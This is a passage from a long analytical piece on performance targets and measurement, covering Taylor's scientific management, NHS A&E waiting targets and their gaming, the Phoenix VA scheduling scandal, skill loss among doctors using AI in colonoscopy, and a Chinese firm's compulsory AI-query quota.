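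These are Taylor's own figures, and he was promoting the system. Harrington Emerson, another efficiency expert, made a bolder claim at hearings on railway freight charges in 1910, testifying that American railways could save a million dollars a day. The federal commission in charge dismissed scientific management in two short paragraphs as still experimental. But the gains in metal cutting are easy to believe, because experiments can find the best cutting speed.

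Taylor also knew that paying for quantity tends to lower quality, and he described how he prevented this at a bicycle-ball factory in Fitchburg, Massachusetts. About 120 young women inspected small steel balls for bearings there. Each woman rolled a row of balls across the back of her left hand under a strong light and used a magnet to pick out those with dents, scratches, soft spots or cracks. Most defects were invisible to an untrained eye.

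Taylor set up checks on accuracy before he tried to raise output. Four trusted inspectors re-examined lots from the day before, and the foreman changed the lot numbers so that they didn't know whose work they were checking. The chief inspector then re-examined one of their lots. Every two or three days, the foreman also made up a lot with a known number of defective balls and mixed it in with the others. Taylor's team then timed the work, measured each woman's output every hour and brought in piece rates. The higher rate rewarded accuracy, not extra output.

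In the end 35 women did the work of 120, in eight and a half hours a day instead of ten and a half. They earned $6.50 to $9.00 a week, up from $3.50 to $4.50. The balls sold under the old system had contained 58% more defective ones than those sold under the new system, which means the new system let through about 37% fewer defects. Taylor described this as a one-third gain in accuracy in 1903, but by 1911 he was calling it two-thirds.

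His explanation for the increase in output doesn't fit his records either. In the later book he gives most of the credit to selecting women with quick perception. But the earlier book follows ten experienced inspectors who stayed throughout, and by the end they were examining 2.42 times as many balls a day. The whole department's output per woman rose about 3.4 times, so selection probably explains only the remaining factor of about 1.4. Better methods, shorter hours, rest breaks and higher pay did more.

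That matters because selection did the most harm. Taylor admitted that it meant laying off many of the "most intelligent, hardest working, and most trustworthy" women because they were not quick enough. He seated the rest too far apart to talk. When he let the women vote on a shorter day for the same pay, they unanimously rejected it, but he shortened the day anyway some months later.

Speed did not crowd out quality in Fitchburg, because the factory could measure both. A steel ball is either cracked or not, and a foreman could put 20 cracked balls in a box and count how many an inspector found. In the multitask model, being able to measure both removes the reason to avoid strong rewards. The quality of most work in a hospital or a benefits office cannot be checked this way.

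### The strike at Watertown

Taylor wrote in 1911 that there had never been a strike among men working under his system. In August of that year, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory near Boston, walked out after managers dismissed one of them for refusing to let an expert time him. They went back after about a week, but by then the dispute was national.

The moulders objected to only part of what Taylor stood for. Westlander (2020) writes in *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar*, a Swedish essay on the strike, that army officers had already tried his ideas in some arsenals with almost no resistance from the workers. Unions had been suspicious for some time, though. Hirose (2014), in a Japanese study of Taylor's testimony, notes that a House committee held its first hearings on the Taylor system in April 1911, more than three months before the strike.

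After the strike, a special committee of three congressmen took evidence from October 1911 to February 1912 and questioned Taylor for more than 12 hours over four days. In March it issued Wilson's seven-page *Report* (1912), which Drury describes as cautiously approving some features of scientific management and condemning others.

Congress went further in 1915, adding a clause to the army's funding that barred the army from using the money to pay supervisors who timed workers with a stopwatch, or to pay bonuses on top of regular wages. Congress kept renewing the ban until 1949. The ban did not cover standard tools, better machines or planning departments.

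### Who held the stopwatch

Taylor argued for taking decisions away from workers on the grounds that timing would replace opinion with fact. The Commission on Industrial Relations (1915), which Congress had set up to investigate unrest among workers, had the economist Robert Hoxie test that claim with two advisers, one representing employers and the other labour. They examined 35 shops and consulting firms over more than a year, and all three agreed on the findings. Taylor and other leaders of the movement had picked nearly all the shops as their best examples, so the findings should be more favourable to the system than those from a random sample would have been.

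Hoxie's team found 17 sources of variation in how the shops timed work and set tasks, any one of which could greatly change the result. The report called the timings "the special sport of individual judgment and opinion". According to the report, a time-study man needed exceptional knowledge, judgment and tact, since he was in effect deciding how hard others should work. But in most shops he was a sort of clerk who earned little more than a good mechanic and had no say in policy. Taylor had promised that the timings would allow for fatigue, but the team found none of the shops doing fatigue studies.

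So these factories still relied on judgment, but it had moved from skilled workers, who knew the job, to junior staff, who often did not. The junior staff's judgments were harder to dispute because they looked like measurements.

Hoxie's team did not condemn the method itself. Workers welcomed better machinery, tool storage and routing of materials, and in the better shops many received more careful training than they could get elsewhere. The team thought a capable person with a stopwatch could set fairer tasks than a foreman who guessed. But it concluded that time study suited routine, repetitive work that needed only moderate skill, and was too expensive for much other work.

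### The minutes saved on a note

Evaluations of AI tools often repeat the first half of Taylor's procedure, as the Department for Work and Pensions did when it estimated Copilot's savings task by task. Taylor at least used a stopwatch, whereas most of these evaluations rely on staff estimates. Someone still makes the choices Hoxie complained about, deciding which tasks to list and whose speed to use as the baseline.

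A bigger problem comes at Taylor's fourth step, dropping useless movements, because somebody has to decide which ones are useless. A council that credits an AI scribe with every minute saved on writing a note assumes that writing produces only the note. Critics in social work and general practice say that practitioners also make sense of a case as they write, by deciding what mattered in a conversation and how it fits with what they already knew.

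A social worker might visit a man with early dementia who tells her that his daughter sorts out his tablets every evening. Twenty minutes later, while talking about his garden, he mentions that his daughter moved to Scotland in June. If the social worker writes the note herself, she may stop at the sentence about the tablets, notice the contradiction and ring the daughter. If an AI scribe drafts the note, it can report both remarks correctly, several paragraphs apart, and she may approve it without connecting them. Anyone checking the draft against the recording, as Taylor's inspectors rechecked the balls, would find no errors.

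The evidence that this happens is mostly testimony. The Christian charity CARE summarised a 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, of social workers who use these tools. Responding to the study, Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, speaking from knowledge of the job rather than from measurements, said that time spent writing "helps you make sense of what you have heard", and that practitioners who leave it to a computer lose an important part of reflective practice.

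One of the study's examples supports him indirectly. A scribe had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts in a client who, according to the social worker, had never mentioned the subject. The social worker caught the error by remembering the conversation. If writing notes helps people remember conversations, those who stop writing them may also become worse at correcting the drafts. Nobody seems to have tested this on social workers.

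There is better evidence from schools. In 2020 Steve Graham and colleagues pooled 56 experiments and found that pupils who wrote about a subject learned more of it, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate gain. But those pupils were learning new material, often with exercises that teachers had designed for the purpose, which is rather different from an experienced social worker filling in the ninth section of an assessment form.

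Much paperwork consists of copying addresses, repeating the same facts in different boxes and typing up remarks that need no interpretation. A practitioner who types during a visit also pays less attention to the person in front of her. The two and a half hours that Swindon cut from writing up an assessment were probably not all spent thinking. Some of that time may have been, though, and the council's figure gives every minute saved the same value.

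An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could show the same filmed visits to two groups of social workers, have one group write the notes and the other correct an AI draft, and then ask both what they would do next and why. If the films contained contradictions like the one about the tablets, the researchers could count how many people noticed them, much as the foreman could with his box of cracked balls.

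### What designers said about efficiency and craft

Concerns about the thinking inside routine work also arise outside the caring professions. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) studied 15 user experience (UX) designers and researchers. Between May and July 2025, they ran online workshops in which participants worked through scenarios about bringing AI into a team, and then interviewed all but one participant individually.

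The designers said they used AI mainly for efficiency, and one said it made them ten times better. Several also worried about what they were no longer practising. A design intern wondered "what muscles are not being used" when the tools did the work. A product designer who had automated his transcription, interview analysis and specifications for developers said he felt he was losing his core skills and becoming easier to replace.

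A senior designer described a different loss. Her team used to argue about designs, and she thought the arguments were often productive. Once AI could produce an answer, colleagues tended to accept it, partly because that seemed less political than siding with a colleague. A task-by-task evaluation would have recorded the shorter meetings as a saving, because nobody would have listed "disagreeing" as a task.

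The designers' employers seldom measured anything that could have settled these worries. Companies often tracked sign-ups and downloads, but nobody counted the repeated prompting and checking that participants described, which some said added to their workload. That effort may well have shrunk, because the tools have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

The study recorded what people thought was happening to their skills but did not test those skills. With only fifteen volunteers, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, it cannot show how common the worry is. One workshop also included a manager alongside people who said that managers like him decided which tools they used. Not all the results resemble Taylor's system, which gave each worker a narrower job. The product designer had just submitted code to his company's software without knowing how to program. AI had widened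 what he could do, but he needed an engineer to review the code and judge whether it was any good.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known attempt to measure a loss of skill after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge the quality of the work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

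Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some examinations without AI. They published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

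The researchers attribute the fall to doctors getting used to the AI's prompts and becoming less attentive when the prompts are missing. Their study cannot establish this because it compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the periods.

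Critics pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies at the four centres in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors who do many more examinations in the same number of weeks may be more tired or hurried, and would then find fewer adenomas even if their skills had not declined. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

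The results with AI switched on strengthen the critics' case. In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than without it but still below the 28.4% they had achieved before it was introduced. Lost skill alone would explain this drop only if it outweighed the AI's help. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower the second-period rates both with and without AI.

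The study is still a reason for hospitals to keep checking whether doctors are losing skill, which is easy to do because many endoscopy units already record each doctor's detection rate. Each month, a unit could choose some lists at random to run without AI, keeping the number of examinations per list the same. If doctors' detection rates on those lists fell over a year while their workload stayed level, fatigue would no longer be a good explanation. A council that wanted to run the same check on note-writing would first have to find a measure of that skill.

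## Hospital waiting targets and the ways staff meet them

In the early 2000s the British government told England's accident and emergency (A&E) departments to finish with nearly every patient within four hours. Some hospitals met this target by cheating or by neglecting other patients, but the target probably also saved thousands of lives a year.

### The four-hour rule

The clock starts when a patient arrives and stops when staff send her home, transfer her or admit her to a ward, so the four-hour limit covers tests and treatment as well as waiting. By the mid-2000s hospitals had to meet it for 98% of patients. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010, and that is still the official standard, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026.

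Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the pressure on managers to meet the target under a system they call "targets and terror". From 2001 the Department of Health published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. It later rated ambulance services and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS) too. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, and a few key ones counted most. Managers with poor ratings faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. A good rating could bring a manager a bonus or a renewed contract, and could bring the organisation lighter inspection.

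By 2011 many hospitals that missed the four-hour target were also paying large financial penalties. Doctors and nurses felt the pressure. A medical student described an electronic whiteboard that turned a patient's name bright red once she had waited three hours.

The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were coming.

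### Three kinds of gaming

Bevan and Hood looked for three kinds of gaming that economists had documented in Soviet factories. One was the ratchet effect, which had also made Midvale's machinists work slowly. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

Bevan and Hood found clear evidence of a ratchet in the NHS only for cost targets in the 1990s. The four-hour target gave hospitals little reason to hold back, because the required level was the same for all of them, whatever they had achieved the year before. A recent bonus scheme does give them a reason. Part of the money went to the ten trusts whose four-hour figure had risen most between March 2024 and March 2025 (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025, *Capital Incentive Schemes*, an analysis for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine). If the NHS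 repeats the scheme on the same terms, a trust that does very well one March will find it harder to win a bonus the following year. Nobody has shown that any trust held back for this reason.

A common target avoids the ratchet effect but encourages a threshold effect, in which results cluster just past the target. From 1996, ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the government made this a key target for the star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%, but services aimed no higher than 75%. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside into towns, which improved the average but left rural patients waiting longer.

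Part of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was not real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute, but the corrected records have a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. The share of calls that services classed as life-threatening also ranged from fewer than 10% to more than 50%, so two services with the same score could be doing very different work.

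Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of work that is not measured. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the weeks when the government measured A&E waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours, which left those ambulances unable to answer other calls. Under a separate target, emergency patients had to reach a hospital bed within 12 hours of admission, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds.

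The worst distortion Bevan and Hood report came from a target for eye clinics. A major hospital met its limit on waits for a first appointment by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, during which the clinic's published figure kept improving.

It is hard to tell how common this gaming was, because nobody audited the data systematically and most cases came to light by accident. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of A&E patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said their visit had been that short. Patients may misjudge their waits, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

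### England compared with Wales

The British government's star ratings covered only England. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland also had tax-funded health services that grew out of the same NHS, and they assessed their hospitals too. But they did not concentrate on a few key targets, publish ratings to shame managers, or attach rewards and penalties to the results.

Bevan and Hood compare waiting times for planned operations and other arranged admissions across the UK. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody on the list in England had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Waits in England had fallen sharply since 2000, while those in the other three countries had not generally improved.

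Auditors who checked 41 English trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Cheating this rare can't explain the whole difference between England and Wales, so much of the fall in waits was probably real. The comparison doesn't show whether patients in England lost anything in exchange. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, or how far worse performance on unmeasured work had offset it.

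### The spike at four hours

Economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) provided better evidence on A&E in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, which analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 major A&E departments in England between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no reliable data from before the target and no comparable hospitals without it, so they estimated the target's effect from the pattern of departures around the threshold.

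The economists counted how many patients left in each ten-minute period after arrival. More than one in ten left in the last ten minutes before four hours, and the number then dropped sharply. A major American hospital without the target had no such spike. To estimate when patients would have left without the target, the economists fitted a smooth curve to the data, leaving out the periods between three hours and six hours 40 minutes. The extra patients before four hours should match the missing patients after it, so the economists set the upper end of the excluded range to make the two equal. The same method, called bunching, can be applied to any figure with a cut-off, including quotas for AI use.

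The target cut the average visit by 7 minutes across all patients and by 19 minutes for those in the affected range. Many patients in that range would have left within four hours anyway, so those whose visits it did shorten saved far more than 19 minutes on average.

The spike might have come from altered records, as in the ambulance services. The economists doubted this because 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, and a hospital willing to falsify times could easily have falsified a few more. The target also changed what happened to patients, which false times alone would not have done.

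The share of patients admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. The extra patients did not have significantly longer stays or more procedures, so doctors had apparently admitted many of them to end their recorded wait. Staff also ordered about 5% more tests, such as X-rays and blood tests. Costs over the next 30 days rose by about 5%.

To estimate the effect on deaths, the economists had to allow for people who stay longer in A&E usually being sicker. Suppose that, without a target, 2% of patients who leave in the fourth hour die within a month, compared with 4% of those who leave later. If the target moves enough of the later patients into the fourth hour to make up a quarter of that group, the fourth-hour death rate should rise to 2.5% if nobody's treatment changes. If the actual rate is 2.2%, the target has prevented some deaths.

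The actual 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower than this calculation predicted, which amounts to one death prevented for every 250 affected patients. Over a year the fall was smaller, at about 3%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research body where part of the work was done, gives the one-year fall as from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

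The target cost about £95 for each affected patient. Given the 0.3-point fall in deaths, that is roughly £32,000 for each death prevented within a year. The NHS usually pays £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in good health, so the target would have been close to acceptable value even if these people had gained only one year. If they lived longer without much extra care, it was very good value.

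### Why shorter waits get the credit

The target changed waits, tests and admissions at once, and any of these changes might have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues tried to separate waits from admissions by dividing patients into 36 groups by diagnosis. Waits and deaths both fell most in the groups with the most dangerous conditions, but extra admissions were no more common in those groups. The economists also compared times when the wards had more or less room, since a hospital can avoid a breach by admitting patients only if it has beds for them. Again, deaths fell where waits fell, and deaths were unrelated to admissions.

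The differences between illnesses also fit this explanation. Deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, strokes and diseases of the blood vessels, for whom an hour's delay can be fatal. Patients with various cancers, who are seriously ill but rarely need treatment within the hour, did not benefit. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of quicker decisions from that of the extra tests that may have made them possible, but both get people treated sooner.

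A more serious objection to the estimate of deaths itself is that doctors under pressure might have hurried the patients who were easiest to finish with and let the sickest stay past four hours. The economists assumed that the two groups were equally ill. If the hurried patients were less ill, the economists expected too many deaths among them, and this sorting alone would make the target appear to save lives.

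Gruber and colleagues tested for sorting by checking whether the hurried patients differed from the others. The two groups matched in age and in their likelihood of arriving by ambulance, and the hurried patients were only slightly more likely to be women. But age, sex and ambulance arrival together explain just 6% of the variation in who dies, and doctors know much more than that about their patients. The pattern across illnesses makes sorting a less likely explanation, since sorting would have to be strong for sepsis and absent for cancer. That remains possible, because sepsis patients vary more than cancer patients in how close to death they are.

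The target probably reduced deaths overall, though by an uncertain amount. The economists call their evidence that shorter waits were responsible "strongly suggestive", which seems fair. A more recent study, which RCEM reported on in February 2026, also links delay to deaths. It estimated one extra death for every 69 patients who wait more than four hours in A&E after a doctor has decided to admit them.

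The study estimates what would happen if the four-hour cut-off ended overnight while staffing, equipment and funding stayed the same, so it leaves out the benefits of any staff hospitals hired to meet the target. It also leaves out harm to people who never came through A&E, such as those whose operations hospitals cancelled, and any general decline in care on the wards.

### Stafford and Phoenix

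That decline was severe at Stafford Hospital in England, where patients between 2005 and 2009 went without help to eat, drink or wash, and some lay for hours in soiled sheets. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the board of the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had not listened to patients or staff and had tolerated poor standards. He traced this partly to the board's focus on meeting national waiting targets, balancing its budget and becoming a foundation trust, a status that gave hospitals more independence.

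The four-hour target did direct harm in Stafford's own A&E department. The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, found in 2009 that managers had moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor problems whose waits were about to pass four hours. Staff had also sent patients to a poorly staffed unit nearby to stop the four-hour clock, and receptionists without medical training had made the first assessment of new arrivals.

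The target was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. Every English hospital had the four-hour target, and most did not end up like Stafford. The trust set out to save £10 million in 2006–07 and cut more than 150 posts, on wards that were already short of nurses. The shortage left staff without the spare time that makes a strong reward safe in the multitask model. Newspapers blamed poor care at Stafford for between 400 and 1,200 deaths, but Francis warned that the statistics could not support any particular number.

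Unlike staff at Stafford, who met their target by moving patients, staff at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, met theirs by recording false dates. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the US health system for former soldiers, wanted patients to get an appointment within 14 days of the date they asked for, and counted the results in managers' performance reviews. Clerks entered the requested date themselves. If a veteran asked for an appointment on 1 March and the first free slot was 1 June, a clerk could offer him that slot, record 1 June as the date he wanted, and report a wait of zero days.

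In April 2014 a retired doctor from the veterans hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, said publicly that the hospital was hiding how long patients waited and that veterans had died while on its waiting lists. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general examined 226 veterans' first primary care appointments. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for them, but the true average was 115. About 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment were not on the official list. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned at the end of May.

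The inspectors later reviewed more than 3,400 cases and found 28 veterans who had faced significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths. The department's own audit showed that Phoenix was not unusual. Across the country, 13% of the scheduling staff interviewed said that someone had told them to enter a false date. The department then removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

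The Phoenix veterans' hospital had more patients than its doctors could see within 14 days, so clerks could not have met the goal honestly. The false dates hurt patients indirectly, because managers in Washington saw short waits and had no reason to send more doctors. The waiting-time statistic had become unreliable under pressure, as Goodhart described, while the failures at Stafford Hospital were closer to Campbell's warning about damage to the work itself.

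### The target in 2026

The NHS last met the 95% standard for a full year in 2013–14. The National Audit Office found that performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9% by 2025–26. Since 2023 NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim goals of 76%, then 78%, and most recently 85% by 2028–29.

Lowering the target level changes which patients a hospital must deal with on time. In Gruber and colleagues' data, doctors admitted about 24 of every 100 A&E patients to a ward. These patients are mostly the sickest and usually take longest. The table shows how many of the 24 a hospital must deal with on time to reach each level, assuming it deals with all of the other 76 on time.

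| Level required | Patients who may exceed four hours | Admitted patients who must leave on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 2 in 100 | 22 of 24 |
| 95% | 5 in 100 | 19 of 24 |
| 78% | 22 in 100 | 2 of 24 |

A hospital can meet a 78% target while nearly ignoring its sickest patients, but to meet a 95% target it must move most of them quickly. The 78% target is even easier to meet in practice because the national figure includes minor injury units. In early 2026, 97% of patients in the smaller units left on time, compared with 60% in major departments, according to the Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times*. RCEM has criticised the 78% level, arguing that it encourages hospital managers to concentrate on people whom staff can treat and send home.

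NHS England has given the critics some support. In a board paper quoted by the charity Patient Safety Learning, it said it would try to reach 78% by targeting areas such as children, patients who do not need admission and "near miss" breaches. Near misses include a patient who leaves after four hours and ten minutes, but not a frail man who has been on a trolley for 14 hours.

Reports of gaming continue, though the evidence is circumstantial. For March 2025, NHS England offered trusts a share of £150 million for buildings and equipment if they did well or improved on A&E waits, some of it for performance in that month alone. One trust's four-hour figure rose from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then fell more steeply than any other trust's. Three trusts that entered the top ten in March had dropped out by April. A senior figure called it "March Madness", according to HSJ's *Bonus fund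 led to 'March madness' and possible gaming in A&E*.

Boothman and colleagues inferred gaming from this timing, without direct evidence of how the trusts had raised their figures. Waits usually improve as winter ends. Nationally, the four-hour figure rose by 1.6 percentage points between February and March 2025, less than in the same months of 2024, and they concluded that changes of this size could be ordinary variation. The case for gaming is much stronger for the few trusts with sudden leaps than for the NHS as a whole. Even those trusts may simply have put extra doctors on for a month, which helps only that month's patients.

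NHS England ran another scheme, worth £80 million, in March 2026. The year before, trusts could win money for their four-hour figure alone, but this time they also had to do well on 12-hour waits. The four-hour figure reached 77.1%, or 64.1% in major departments, the best since summer 2021, according to RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026). More than 135,000 people still waited 12 hours or longer that month. Church (2026) reports in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* that the number was above 170,000 by October.

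The target is not to blame for most of these long waits. The Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* examined Homerton Hospital in east London, which dealt with 81.7% of its A&E patients within four hours in 2025–26, while 972 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed. The trust's board papers attributed the longest delays mainly to rising demand, more complex patients and a shortage of free beds. About one bed in six held a patient who was well enough to leave but had no care home place or help at home. Dealing with minor cases more slowly would not have freed any of those beds.

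Nationally, an average of 2,241 patients were waiting in A&E corridors in any 24-hour period in May 2026, and the share of people waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since before the pandemic, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. The NAO recommended that the NHS routinely monitor patients' experience, which the four-hour figure does not measure.

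### When a crude target does net good

The four-hour target is crude because it treats a sprained wrist and a stroke alike, but that is partly why it worked. Doctors often don't know what is wrong with a patient on arrival, so a rule that sped up care only for stroke patients would miss someone whose stroke looked like a migraine. The Institute for Fiscal Studies also points out that hospitals could manipulate diagnoses to meet such a rule. In 2019 the NHS began testing alternatives at 14 trusts, which did not report four-hour figures again until May 2023, according to the Nuffield Trust's *NHS performance dashboard*. The NHS has kept the four-hour standard.

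A crude target is most likely to do good when what it measures is valuable in itself. Treating a patient with sepsis an hour sooner helps her even if the doctor's only motive is to meet the target. Seeing new patients quickly at an eye clinic does them little good if the clinic then fails to treat them.

Staff must also be able to meet the target by doing the job. IFS judges the target favourably, but with the qualification that it works when hospitals are broadly meeting it. The estimate of lives saved comes from 2011 to 2013, when most hospitals were, and it may not apply to those with wards full of people who cannot leave. Stafford had too few nurses and Phoenix had too few doctors, and both responded to unreachable goals in ways that left patients worse off. Lowering the goal to a reachable level causes its own problem, as the 78% level shows, so when beds are short there may be no good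 level to choose.

Staff who are judged by a target should not control the records used to judge them. Ambulance crews and appointment clerks could change a recorded time with a keystroke, while a crowded A&E waiting room is harder to hide. Bevan and Hood proposed independent audits of the data, random checks and more inspection visits. Somebody also has to monitor the work that the target doesn't measure, which is partly why the government added a set of clinical indicators for A&E in 2011.

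A target for hours saved by an AI scribe would meet few of these conditions. A shorter wait helps a stroke patient directly, but an hour saved helps a client only if somebody spends it on her. Staff estimates of time saved are as easy to adjust as the dates in Phoenix. A council that has already cut posts because it expected the saving may have set its social workers a goal they cannot reach honestly.

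## Counting AI use and output instead of results

Many companies set targets for how much their staff use AI rather than for the hours it saves. They expect the benefits to follow from use, which is easy to log but also easy to fake.

### Why firms count use

A company can rarely tell what its AI tools are worth. If a programmer uses an assistant to redesign part of a payment system, the benefit may be an outage that never happens, and nobody can say how much of the credit belongs to the assistant. But the company can count how many times she used it by the end of the day. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) writes that he would rather measure long-term outcomes, but they arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon therefore sometimes counted how many people had adopted AI tools, or how many tokens (the units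 of text an AI model processes, each about four characters long) they used.

These counts are coarse. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has used the assistant once in 28 days as an active user. Young (2026) points out in *Adoption Telemetry* that a person who tries it twice a week therefore looks the same as one who has rebuilt her job around it. Microsoft also has a finer scale, on which a "power user" has used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks and averages 15 or more actions a week, whether or not those actions are useful. Young, a consultant, proposes tracking whole teams through five stages of adoption instead, but has tested the method only on simulated staff.

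Managers then start to expect a certain level of use. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Meta's head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Some pressure to use AI may be justified, because people put off learning a new tool even when it would help them, and a requirement can get them past the first awkward hours.

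### A compulsory 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that applied this pressure. The researchers could read every query its staff sent. MedTech Corp (a pseudonym) makes medical devices in China. On 1 March 2025 it gave its roughly 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to write a client profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had sent it a query.

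On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target once faced a formal warning, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order did get people to try the tool. The share who had used it at least once rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. Every branch started on the same day, so the researchers had no comparison group, and some of these people would have tried it anyway. But a jump of 31 percentage points in one month is hard to explain without the order. After three months under the order, four in ten had never used the tool. Either the branches did not enforce the rule on everyone or many people preferred to risk the fine.

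Most of those who complied did little more than the rule required. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220, a threshold effect like the rush of A&E departures just before four hours. They also left many of their queries until the end of the month. Each of the last few working days accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

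The researchers classed 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one that the same person had sent earlier that month. They used a language model to identify personal and irrelevant queries, and its labels closely matched the majority view of three human readers on a sample of 1,000 queries.

The true share of padding was probably higher, because an employee would have passed as working if she asked for the dimensions of a catheter she had no interest in, or changed a word each time she repeated a question. Some exact repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but such attempts would not pile up just before the monthly deadline, as these repeats did.

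### Cutting the requirement to 100

After three months, branches told headquarters that staff found the 200-query requirement time-consuming and hard to meet. In July headquarters halved it to 100 without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and the branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to 100 immediately, eight switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing 200 at the end of the year.

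This confusion allowed Gong and colleagues to run something close to an experiment. They compared how much each employee's use changed after her branch switched with how much use changed over the same months in branches still on 200. For example, if use fell by 40 queries in a branch that switched and by 11 in branches that hadn't, they would attribute 29 of the 40 to the switch.

Queries fell by an estimated 28.7 per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of that drop, or about 90%. Other queries fell by 2.7, too little to distinguish from no change.

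In that last group, queries with the top score for relevance to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month, so less relevant queries must have fallen by about 14. Some of the dropped queries were probably padding that looked like work.

| | 200 required | 100 required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active users who sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who went more than 10% over it | 5% | 25% |
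| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The lower requirement reduced the padding but did not end it, and people still stopped at the threshold almost as often. Employees whose totals had been close to 200 cut useful queries along with useless ones. The others replaced padding with useful queries, so their total use barely changed.

The estimate for useful queries is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a loss of nearly 12 a month to a gain of about six. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss grew and became marginally significant. The cut may therefore have reduced useful queries, though by much less than the fall in the total would suggest.

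The study's most surprising result is that monthly sales rose by 7% among the 500 or so sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see. A salesperson who dropped 50 pointless queries a month, each taking two minutes, would save an hour and 40 minutes, about 1% of a working month. For sales to rise by 7%, either the pointless queries must have done more harm than the time they took, perhaps because they fell in the last days of the month when she was trying to close deals, or the queries she still sent must have become much more useful. Gong and colleagues suggest both explanations but could not separate them, because they did not observe whether anybody used the assistant's answers.

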